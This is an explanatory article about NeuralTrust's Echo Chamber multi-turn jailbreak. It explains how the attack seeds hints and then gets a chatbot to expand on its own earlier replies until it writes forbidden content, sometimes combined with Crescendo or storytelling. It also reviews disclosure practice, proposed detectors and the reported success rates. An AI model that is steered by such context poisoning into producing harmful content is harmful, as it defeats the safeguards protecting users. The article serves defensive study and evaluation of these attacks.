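# NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber jailbreak of June 2025

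## What NeuralTrust announced and how vendors responded

In June 2025, NeuralTrust, a security company in Barcelona, published a method for jailbreaking chatbots called Echo Chamber. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Echo Chamber uses several messages, none of which needs to state the forbidden request. NeuralTrust reported success rates above 90% in some categories on models from OpenAI and Google. In January 2026, its researchers published a paper reporting lower success rates on a different test.

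### Context, guardrails and turns

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The model does not retain a conversation by itself, so each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software feeds the model the text of the conversation so far, called the context. This lets a user ask the chatbot to shorten its last answer without pasting that answer in again. It also means that the model builds each new reply partly from its earlier ones.

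Developers add guardrails to this process, meaning any safeguards against harmful output. They train the model to decline certain requests, and many add separate filters that screen incoming messages or outgoing replies. A filter that examines messages one at a time cannot detect harm that is apparent only across several messages.

Many jailbreaks fit into one message, in which the user disguises the whole request to get it past the guardrail, for instance with deliberate misspellings. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply, so that no single message carries all of it. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) dates the first such attacks to around 2023. In the simple case described in The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs*, the user opens with something innocuous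 and then asks progressively worse questions, as in Crescendo, an earlier technique from Microsoft.

NeuralTrust calls Echo Chamber's technique context poisoning, which means filling the context with material that makes a harmful reply more likely. Echo Chamber is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only ordinary access to the chatbot, not to the model's weights or code.

### The June 2025 announcement

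NeuralTrust started in 2024 and sells protection to companies that build products on language models. Ahmad Alobaid, who led its AI engineering team, found the method during routine tests of language models. Alobaid was not trying to find a new jailbreak and, in SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*, described having "stumbled" on this one. Alobaid first suspected an error but continued out of curiosity about where the conversation would lead.

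The company published the method on Monday 23 June 2025 in a blog post, NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025). The post names five models:

- GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, from OpenAI;
- Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Gemini-2.5-flash, from Google.

Most of these are the small, cheap versions that a developer sells beside its main model. The full GPT-4.1 was not among them, so the June claim about that family is based on its smallest model. Later descriptions were less specific. In its press release of 26 June, NeuralTrust (2025) referred to "GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5", without the word "flash". At the start of *AI Security Turning Point*, an article for the trade site TechRepublic, Abdullahi (2025) referred to "OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini". A reader who saw only these descriptions could easily assume that NeuralTrust had tested the companies' strongest models.

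NeuralTrust's main claim was that Echo Chamber had an attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden content) of more than 90% in half of the categories tested, which were sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography. It reported rates of about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Most successful attempts took one to three turns. NeuralTrust's press release listed "illegal instructions" among the categories above 90%, although its post three days earlier had placed illegal activity in the lowest group. The post has the fuller breakdown and is the better guide to what the company measured.

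NeuralTrust had a commercial interest in the finding. It sells TrustGate, an AI gateway (software that screens traffic between a client's application and the language model), and TrustTest, a red-teaming tool that attacks a client's own system to find weaknesses. By the time of the press release, NeuralTrust had added Echo Chamber to both so that clients could simulate the attack and block it. Its chief operating officer, Alejandro Domingo, said in the release that "static, single-prompt analysis is obsolete" and that the company was pioneering the alternative. *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that, after a later demonstration on GPT-5, the NeuralTrust engineer Martí Jordà Roca advised organisations that proper red teaming and an AI gateway could mitigate the problem. The same company therefore devised the attack, ran the June tests, counted the successes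 and sold the remedy. This is common in the security industry and does not make the result wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent figures as well. The 2026 paper is only partly independent, since three of its four authors work at NeuralTrust, including the chief executive, Joan Vendrell.

The trade press also relied on NeuralTrust's account. SecurityWeek covered the method on the day of the post, TechRepublic followed a day later, and The Hacker News and SC Media ran their own pieces. All four took their success rates from NeuralTrust, and none reported running the attack. According to SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context*, its reporter asked NeuralTrust whether the technique could produce phishing messages or malware, or leak sensitive information, but received no answer. In August, the OECD's online AI incident monitor added an entry, *Researchers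 Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), but its summary is marked as AI-generated and restates NeuralTrust's account. In a passage evidently added later to the press release page, NeuralTrust calls Echo Chamber a "worldwide benchmark" and cites coverage in outlets with over 21 million readers a month, which is not evidence that anyone reproduced the results.

In January 2026, TechRepublic's editors added a note to Abdullahi's article crediting a company called MindGardenAI with "originally reporting the news". The article now attributes the research to Alobaid and the original report to Nick Gamb of MindGardenAI. This might mean that Gamb was the first to write about NeuralTrust's work or had described something similar earlier. TechRepublic does not explain which, and one search for a publication by MindGardenAI itself found nothing, so the note does not establish who discovered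 the technique.

### Who was told, and who answered

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker before they tell the public, a practice known as responsible disclosure. Neither NeuralTrust's June post on Echo Chamber nor its press release mentions such notice, but NeuralTrust's chief operating officer told Abdullahi that Google and OpenAI had both been notified. Abdullahi gives no date, so it is unclear whether the two companies heard before 23 June or at the same time as everyone else. Abdullahi adds that "the company" had put protections on its systems. In context this most likely means NeuralTrust, so it should not be taken as a report of a fix at Google or OpenAI.

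Alobaid and colleagues make a firmer commitment in the paper, writing that they follow responsible disclosure and notified the providers of the affected models before releasing the work. The paper also gives no names, dates or replies. The affected models include DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Grok 4 as well as OpenAI's and Google's, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were presumably notified too. But the researchers say only that they gave notice before the paper's release, and by then the method had been public for half a year. Notice at that stage would have been too late to keep the technique from circulating, but it could still help providers prepare for the automated attack tool released with the paper, which the researchers say is for defensive use.

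The one documented case of a vendor failing to answer is from August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and NeuralTrust announced a jailbreak of it within a day. A NeuralTrust spokesperson said the company had contacted OpenAI and heard nothing back, according to Çelebi. NeuralTrust's head of growth, Rodrigo Fernández Baón, said it would be "more than happy" to share its findings. OpenAI also did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Çelebi's article appeared on 12 August, so OpenAI had been silent for at most five days, including a weekend, which is little evidence of what it did afterwards.

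The coverage reviewed here contains no public reply from Google, OpenAI or xAI to any of NeuralTrust's reports. The companies may have replied privately or in public elsewhere. They could also have retrained a model or adjusted a filter without announcing it.

Vendors sometimes dispute jailbreak claims publicly. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic had just advertised the model's safeguards.

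### How vendors treat jailbreak reports

Vendors may have said little partly because of how large developers sort incoming reports. Most run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but the two companies NeuralTrust named in June 2025 both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programmes.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers, among other things, hidden instructions in third-party text that hijack a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives as examples those that produce rude language or information anyone can easily find with a search engine. It will consider rewarding, case by case, flaws that open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Echo Chamber would probably meet neither condition, because NeuralTrust's stock demonstration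 was a manual for a Molotov cocktail, which is not hard to find, and a weakness in how a model handles whole conversations has no single component to repair.

Biology is the exception. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned an earlier contest into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme pays for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a whole set of predetermined biosafety challenges. Researchers must apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement, so their findings may never become public, even if OpenAI pays for them.

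Google's rules are similar. It launched a dedicated AI reward programme in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* dates the announcement to 6 October. The programme pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for attacks such as altering a victim's account or data. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google says a reward scheme is the wrong format for content problems, but it still asks people to report them through its products' feedback functions, with details of the model and the context.

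Neither programme existed in June 2025, so these rules did not govern NeuralTrust's first report. Google had been paying for some AI flaws under an older scheme since 2023, but two of its engineering managers later admitted that the scope of those rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Under the current rules, the companies collect jailbreaks through feedback and study them in bulk, and they reward individual jailbreaks only in a few dangerous fields.

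A case from two months before Echo Chamber is a useful comparison because a neutral body handled it and recorded the dates. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, then publishes them. Its note of 25 April 2025, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, covers two other methods, one of which, "Inception", relies on fictional scenarios. Between them, the methods worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and X. The center rated the jailbreaks "low severity on their own" but was more concerned that nearly identical wording worked on so many systems.

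The CERT Coordination Center had notified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, seven weeks before publishing its note. Meta had more than five weeks' notice and X had 17 days. According to the note's summary, various vendors provided statements and altered their services. But the center published a statement only from DeepSeek, and recorded that it had received none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Much like the bounty rules, DeepSeek regarded the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not as a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its protections. Since a university center with a standing procedure gave seven companies weeks of notice and published only one reply, it is unremarkable that none visibly answered NeuralTrust, a small Spanish firm.

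"Inception" came up again in December 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site, concerns a researcher who had described seven jailbreaks that July with colleagues from the same Carnegie Mellon group. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude. The researcher says that Anthropic marked the reports "resolved", that a new test shortly before the company's stock market listing found Claude still vulnerable to "Inception" with exactly the same prompts, and that emails about it went unanswered. The researcher is very probably David Kuszmar. The Greek report links to an IEEE Spectrum article that AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* connects with Kuszmar, and the CERT Coordination Center credits "Inception" to the same person under a slightly different spelling. Kuszmar's own account of the December test did not turn up, so the complaint rests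 on a secondhand account of one side. If it is accurate, a vendor can close a report while the method still works, and a published reply would not have fixed that problem.

Outsiders also lack an agreed scale for judging which jailbreaks need an urgent response. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreak severity that it had been developing with partner organisations.

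## How the attack works and what could detect it

Echo Chamber works because a chatbot's earlier replies become part of the context for its later ones. The attacker first hints at a subject without asking for anything forbidden, and the model writes something about it. The attacker then asks the model to expand on parts of what it has written, so the context gradually fills with related material from the model itself. The attack is named after this loop, which makes each new request look like a small continuation of the conversation.

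A guardrail that checks incoming messages one at a time has little evidence of the attack, because ordinary users often ask for more detail on an earlier point. A filter on outgoing replies has a better chance of detecting it, because the attack succeeds only if the model eventually writes the forbidden content. NeuralTrust's accounts mostly concern incoming messages.

### Five descriptions of one method

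NeuralTrust's descriptions of the method vary. Its June 2025 blog post lists six steps, and its press release three days later lists three. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, August 2025) lists four. The research paper, dated November 2025 and published in January 2026, lists five. The October 2026 revision of *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), a company page, lists six steps that differ from the six in the June post.

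Part of the difference is in how the steps are counted. The first step in June is the attacker choosing a goal, which involves no message. Alobaid and colleagues drop that step in the paper and keep the other five under nearly the same names. But the step of "invoking" the poisoned context has changed. In June it meant referring back to something risky that the model had already written, while in the paper it means sending the opening message.

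Pignati's version departs further. In its last three stages, the attacker switches to Crescendo because the conversation has stopped making progress. Pignati presents this combination of two attacks as Echo Chamber and cites for it the success rates that NeuralTrust reported in June, before NeuralTrust had published the combination.

All five descriptions include an early hint at the subject and later requests that the model build on its own text. Everything else varies, including how the attacker steers the topic and whether the attacker uses a story or a second technique.

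### Six steps in three turns

NeuralTrust reported in June that most successful attempts took one to three turns. In *NeuralTrust’s Echo Chamber*, a Substack critic asked three chatbots how the attack's six steps could fit into so few turns. Claude and Gemini answered that the claim was inconsistent with the description, while GPT-5 at first suggested that NeuralTrust might be counting turns in its own way. The critic thought one or two turns unrealistic and three doubtful.

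In their paper's worked example, Alobaid and colleagues carried out the first three steps by hand in a single message. The fourth step, choosing which part of the reply to pursue, requires no message. Only the last step needs further messages, and it may need just one. Two turns can therefore be enough, as in the demonstration in NeuralTrust's press release.

A success in one turn is harder to explain, because the model has not yet written anything that it could echo. Either the opening message succeeded on its own, without a loop, or NeuralTrust began counting turns after the opening. The June post does not define a turn, but Pignati's page gives some support to the second reading, since it describes a Grok 4 test that succeeded "in a single turn after Echo Chamber priming".

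The "multi-turn" label is accurate for most of the reported successes, but only just. Alobaid and colleagues cite work by Ha and colleagues showing that many multi-turn attacks can be compressed into single prompts. Echo Chamber differs from a one-message jailbreak less in the length of the conversation than in having the model supply part of the material the attacker relies on.

### Whether every message looks harmless

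In its June post, NeuralTrust claimed that the method works "without ever issuing an explicitly dangerous prompt". The company's GPT-5 example supports only a weaker claim. In the first message that Jordà reproduces, the user names the weapon among several harmless words, and in a later one the user asks for practical detail within a story. Neither message is a plain request for instructions, and the weapon's name also appears in innocent history questions. But a crude filter on that word would have stopped the conversation at its first message, so Pignati's statement that such attacks avoid every "prohibited keyword" depends on which words a filter prohibits.

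Pignati also reports that Grok 4 flagged some early attempts because their hints were too direct, so individual messages were sometimes suspicious enough to detect. However, no single message in the published example contains the complete request.

### Why it might work

Alobaid and colleagues attribute the effect to "consistency bias", a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. This resembles the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Jordà gives a similar explanation for the GPT-5 jailbreak, saying that the model adds detail to keep a story coherent.

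This is a hypothesis. NeuralTrust wrote in June that the attack manipulates the model's "internal state", but its black-box tests recorded only messages and replies, not what happened inside the model. The same results would appear if models were poor at recognising a forbidden subject in disguise. Alobaid has suggested something similar, telling TechTalks in *‘Echo chamber’ jailbreak attack bypasses GPT-5’s new safety system* that language models are "still catching up when it comes to reading between the lines". That explanation also has a problem, because the attack depends on the model understanding the hints well enough to write about them.

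Research on ordinary conversations gives the consistency idea some support. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on real multi-turn chats, varying how much of the earlier conversation they could see. Replacing a model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often maintained or improved the quality of its answers. With the full replies in view, models tended to rehash them and repeat old mistakes. In one case, a model asked to switch to a different method of data analysis introduced a bug by keeping a setting from the previous method. These were errors of fact and style, not safety failures, but they show models relying too heavily on their own words even when nobody is attacking them. Summarising past replies might also make Echo Chamber less effective, though the paper did not test this against jailbreaks.

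A Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), examined Crescendo, another multi-turn jailbreak, through models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. The researchers used two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They trained a classifier on the activations to separate harmful from benign exchanges, and it was over 99% accurate on single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful replies from five successful attacks. The classifier marked a smaller share of the same reply as harmful as more of the preceding conversation was included in the model's context.

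That fits NeuralTrust's view that the context shifts how the model processes a request. In a second experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into one user message, removing the markers that show which passages the model wrote, and the results were nearly identical. If the model were holding to its own earlier commitments, removing those markers should have changed the results. Hiding the content of the earlier replies made the classifier rate the final reply as more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others. The content of the context therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it, at least for Crescendo on this small model. They caution that their classifier may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

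### NeuralTrust's three proposals

The June post recommends three defences, describing each in about a sentence and giving no error rates. NeuralTrust sells protection of this general kind, so independent tests of similar detectors are better evidence of how well these defences might work.

"Context-aware safety auditing" would scan the conversation history for emerging risk, but this is difficult because real conversations are messy. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), Sheta, Masoudi and two colleagues adapted an existing single-message detector to conversations and tested it on 537 jailbreaks written by people. They first set its alarm threshold using tidy, machine-written innocent chats, and it flagged about 9% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 91% of real innocent chats. Real users role-play, discuss sensitive policy questions and lose their tempers,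 and the detector could not reliably tell this from an attack.

Giving the detector more of the conversation did not help either. A detector's score here is the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random innocent chat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sheta and Masoudi's detector scored 0.81 when it examined each user message separately and kept the highest result, but 0.74 when it examined all the user's messages together. They think the innocent messages diluted the signal. Against successful Crescendo attacks, it scored 0.50 on separate messages and 0.32 on combined messages, where it usually ranked the attacks as more innocent than ordinary chats. On a second model, combined messages scored slightly higher than separate ones, though neither score was far above chance.

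*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports the opposite effect for a different detector. Giving it all the user's messages so far, instead of only the latest one, cut false alarms from 51% to 22% of innocent conversations and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. A detector that flags 22% of innocent conversations would still be unusable in a public chatbot, but whether history helps evidently depends on the detector. Both tests left out the model's replies, which contain much of the evidence in an Echo Chamber attack, so auditing the whole conversation might work better than either result suggests.

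"Toxicity accumulation scoring" would give each message a risk score and watch the total. A weighted average can never exceed the highest single score, so twenty mildly suspicious messages still average out as mildly suspicious. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) therefore adds together the highest score, how persistently risk appears, and how many kinds of risk appear. This method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 real innocent conversations. But the scores come from a library of text patterns, so hints that avoid telltale wording would score close to zero and add little to the total. A system sensitive enough to count such hints would probably also flag a crime novelist or a nurse asking a series of questions about overdoses.

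A learned system could detect subtler signs. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that updates a running summary of the user's intent after each message. On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 innocent conversations, its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two widely used guard models. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Albrethsen and colleagues work at Highflame, another security vendor, and some of the test conversations came from the same collections as their training data, although the samples were different.

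"Indirection detection" would recognise messages that implicitly draw on earlier context. Of the three proposals, it comes closest to targeting what is distinctive about Echo Chamber, but it would also be the easiest to get wrong. Huang and colleagues found that only 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats are self-contained. Most of the rest refer back to something, so a detector that flagged every back-reference would flag most conversations. It would need to examine what the message refers to and judge whether expanding on it would be harmful, which requires reading the model's replies, as in the first proposal.

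The research paper recommends more conventional measures: removing harmful material from training data, red-teaming models with multi-turn attacks, and adding input and output filters. Alobaid and colleagues concede that complete coverage is difficult, particularly for misinformation.

### What the labs have published

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the request is harmful. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, which made them vulnerable to anyone who could disguise that intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer method. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe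 reply therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a substantial one.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, an older model trained to refuse. The gain was 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts, which had both innocent and harmful uses, and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them had moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in safety training. In that comparison, safe-completion training helped on ambiguous prompts and made little difference on malicious ones. The researchers did not report separate results for multi-turn jailbreaks.

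TechTalks argues that Echo Chamber exploits safe-completion training, because an ambiguous story encourages the model to be as helpful as it can within it. This is possible, but one success on GPT-5 isn't enough to show it. Echo Chamber had already worked on GPT-4o, which predates safe completions, and in Alobaid and colleagues' tests the small GPT-5 models were jailbroken less often than GPT-4.1. NeuralTrust attacked gpt-5-chat, while Yuan and colleagues' published figures are for GPT-5 Thinking. A fair test would run Echo Chamber against Yuan and colleagues' matched pair of models.

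OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates that look for signs of danger that are subtle or build up over a conversation, mainly in users who may be in distress. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI plans to explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. These gains may not carry over to deliberate attacks, because a person in distress is not trying to evade detection.

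Anthropic has published the most direct test of a filter that checks replies in context. Its earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply in the context of the full conversation as the model writes it. Paid testers then tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate.

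The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the final version has two stages. A probe that needs very little compute reads the protected model's activations during every reply and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the text. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system ran in the background and flagged 0.05% of queries, so at most 0.05% were false alarms. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. An outside gateway such as NeuralTrust's could not copy the first stage for a closed model, because only the developer can read the activations.

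This is much stronger evidence than exists for any of NeuralTrust's proposals, but it covers a narrow range of harms. Anthropic trained and tested these classifiers on weapons of mass destruction, whereas Echo Chamber's published demonstrations involve hate speech, misinformation and a petrol bomb. A filter for hate speech would face far more borderline cases and would be unlikely to raise so few false alarms. Probes may also be unreliable in long conversations, since those that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single turns became worse at detecting harm as conversations grew longer. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses".

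## How it was tested and what the numbers show

NeuralTrust tested Echo Chamber in June, July and August 2025, and its January 2026 paper added a manual and an automated test. The tasks, the models and the definition of success changed each time, and only the automated test compared Echo Chamber with other attacks.

### June 2025: eight categories

For its first test, NeuralTrust adapted eight categories of forbidden content from Microsoft's work on Crescendo. It prepared two "steering seeds", texts that nudge the conversation in a chosen direction, and made ten attempts per seed in each category. Success rates were above 90% in four categories, about 80% in two and above 40% in the last two, profanity and illegal activity. Since every category had the same number of attempts, the overall average was at least about 75%. NeuralTrust did not publish that average, which would have been a fairer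 headline figure than 90%.

NeuralTrust reports 200 attempts per model, but the eight categories, two seeds and ten attempts it describes multiply to 160. Ten categories would produce 200, so the company may have left two out of its write-up, or the figure may be a mistake. The number of models is also unclear. NeuralTrust's summary names five, while its account of the method refers to "two leading LLMs", which might mean two families of models, OpenAI's and Google's. The whole test had between 320 and 1,000 attempts, depending on which figures are right.

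Each category had 20 attempts per model, so a rate above 90% on one model means at least 19 successes. The 95% confidence interval for 19 successes out of 20 runs from about 76% to 99%. The uncertainty is larger than that because all 20 attempts relied on the same two seeds. If one seed happened to suit a category, ten attempts would have been more likely to succeed.

NeuralTrust counted an attempt as successful if the model produced "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" without a refusal or a safety warning. Under that rule, an attempt could succeed without giving the attacker what they wanted, and one offensive sentence in a story could count as much as a complete set of instructions. NeuralTrust does not say who or what judged the outputs. It concedes that some were ambiguous or incomplete and led to "occasional false positives", but does not say how many. It also instructs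 the attacker to abandon the attack if the model resists early on. NeuralTrust does not say whether it counted abandoned attempts as failures, and leaving them out would have raised the success rates.

The test had no baseline either. NeuralTrust showed one model refusing one direct request, for a petrol bomb manual, but did not report how often the models would have produced sexist or violent text when asked directly. It also did not run another jailbreak on the same tasks. It published no results for individual models, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-4o was harder to jailbreak than the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. NeuralTrust also explains its results inconsistently. It calls the four categories with success rates above 90% the "most tightly guarded", then attributes the low success rates for profanity and illegal activity to stricter enforcement in those areas.

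Later accounts raised some of these figures. NeuralTrust's press release put illegal activity in the top group, and SC Media changed "approximately 80%" for misinformation and self-harm to more than 80%.

### July 2025: Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and NeuralTrust announced a jailbreak two days later. Echo Chamber did not manage it alone in the first test. After Grok 4 flagged the first hints, milder ones brought the model closer to writing instructions for a Molotov cocktail, but this "wasn't sufficient on its own", as NeuralTrust put it in a passage quoted in SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. The researchers then switched to Crescendo and succeeded within two more turns.

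NeuralTrust then tested the combination on three objectives hand-picked from the Crescendo paper, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. It succeeded 67% of the time on the Molotov cocktail objective, 50% on methamphetamine and 30% on toxins.

The two news reports and Pignati's later account on NeuralTrust's site all omit the number of attempts. If NeuralTrust made the same number of attempts at each objective and rounded the percentages to the nearest point, it needed at least 30 per objective, or 90 conversations conducted by hand in two days. Much smaller, unequal samples would give the same percentages, such as two successes in three attempts, one in two, and three in ten. With samples that small, the differences between the objectives would mean very little.

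The definition of success was stricter than in June because Pignati required step-by-step output that matched the objective. The target was easier in one respect, because Grok 4 ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company normally gives a model before users reach it. Pignati cites tests by another security firm, SplxAI, in which Grok 4 followed hostile instructions more than 99% of the time without a system prompt. Pignati also says the attacks work with a system prompt, but the Grok 4 test did not include one.

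NeuralTrust did not report running Crescendo alone on Grok 4, so the test cannot show how much Echo Chamber contributed to the result. The claims also became firmer. In 2025 the company wrote that the switch to Crescendo "typically succeeds within two iterations" and that the model sometimes detected the intent and refused. According to Pignati's version, revised in October 2026, the combination succeeded within two Crescendo turns in every case where Echo Chamber had "established a foothold". That claim is hard to test without a definition of a foothold, because any failure could be blamed on the lack of a foothold.

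### August 2025: GPT-5

The evidence on GPT-5 is even thinner. Jordà's original post covers one objective, again the Molotov cocktail, and describes one successful conversation with gpt-5-chat, one of several models OpenAI released under the GPT-5 name. Jordà combined Echo Chamber with a fictional story and presented the results as qualitative. The post does not report how many conversations failed, so it gives no success rate.

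Reporters wrote about the model as a whole, under headlines such as Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* and Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*. Both headlines are accurate in that one success proves a safeguard can fail, but they don't show whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in fifty.

The model version can also change the result a great deal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode and changing nothing else lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by almost 45 percentage points. A success on gpt-5-chat is therefore weak evidence about the versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering.

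NeuralTrust has since rewritten its GPT-5 page, and the October 2026 version makes the evidence look broader. It lists hate speech and "procedural harmful information" as further targets but reports no results for them. A table headed "GPT-5 Security Profile" gives Echo Chamber's success rate for violence and hate as above 90%, but that figure comes from the June test, before GPT-5 was released. The only success rates NeuralTrust has published for Echo Chamber on GPT-5 models, in the 2026 paper, are below 20%.

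### January 2026: the manual test

Alobaid and colleagues first attacked five models by hand: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. They tried to get each model to write a racist manifesto, an article claiming that all vaccines are unsafe, and instructions for a Molotov cocktail. They succeeded on 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, failing only to get the Molotov instructions from the full GPT-4.1.

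An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in up to four attempts. In most attempts, the researchers also used backtracking, which means withdrawing a refused message and trying another version, so that the refusal is removed from the context. Where a chat service did not let them edit a message, they started a new conversation. They do not explain whether an edited message counted as a new attempt, so they may have sent many more than four versions of some messages.

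Repeated attempts can raise a success rate. Suppose an attack works 45% of the time and each attempt is independent. Four attempts would all fail about 9% of the time (0.55⁴), so the attacker would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. The manual result of 14 out of 15, or 93%, is therefore compatible with a much lower rate per attempt. It is useful evidence that a patient expert could get past the safeguards of these five systems, but it does not measure how often a single conversation would succeed.

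### January 2026: the automated test

The paper's second test is the best evidence on Echo Chamber. Alobaid and colleagues built a tool in which a language model writes the attacker's messages, adapting them to the target's replies until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. They ran it on seven models from OpenAI and Google. For comparison, they ran Crescendo and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a fixed, single-message jailbreak prompt that had circulated online for years.

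The 12 tasks came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The researchers followed the procedure in the Crescendo paper. They used GPT-4 to sort the requests into violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation, then took the three most harmful in each group. They also confirmed that every model refused all 12 when asked directly. NeuralTrust had not reported this check in June.

Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of runs, Crescendo in 28.6% and DAN in 9.5%. The paper gives only percentages, but they can be converted into counts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, Echo Chamber's rate was 72.7%, which is 8 out of 11. Crescendo's was 33.3%, or 4 out of 12. Doing the same for every model gives these totals:

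| Target model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All models** | **36 of 80** | **24 of 84** | **8 of 84** |

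The totals match the published averages exactly, as do the counts calculated from the paper's results by category and by task. The researchers therefore appear to have run each attack about once per task and model. A single run may succeed or fail by chance, because the models' replies are partly random.

Four Echo Chamber runs are missing, one from each category and each on a different model. Alobaid and colleagues do not explain why, but they mention that the model writing the attacks sometimes refused, which may be the reason. The missing runs make little difference overall, since Echo Chamber's success rate would still be 42.9% if all four had failed.

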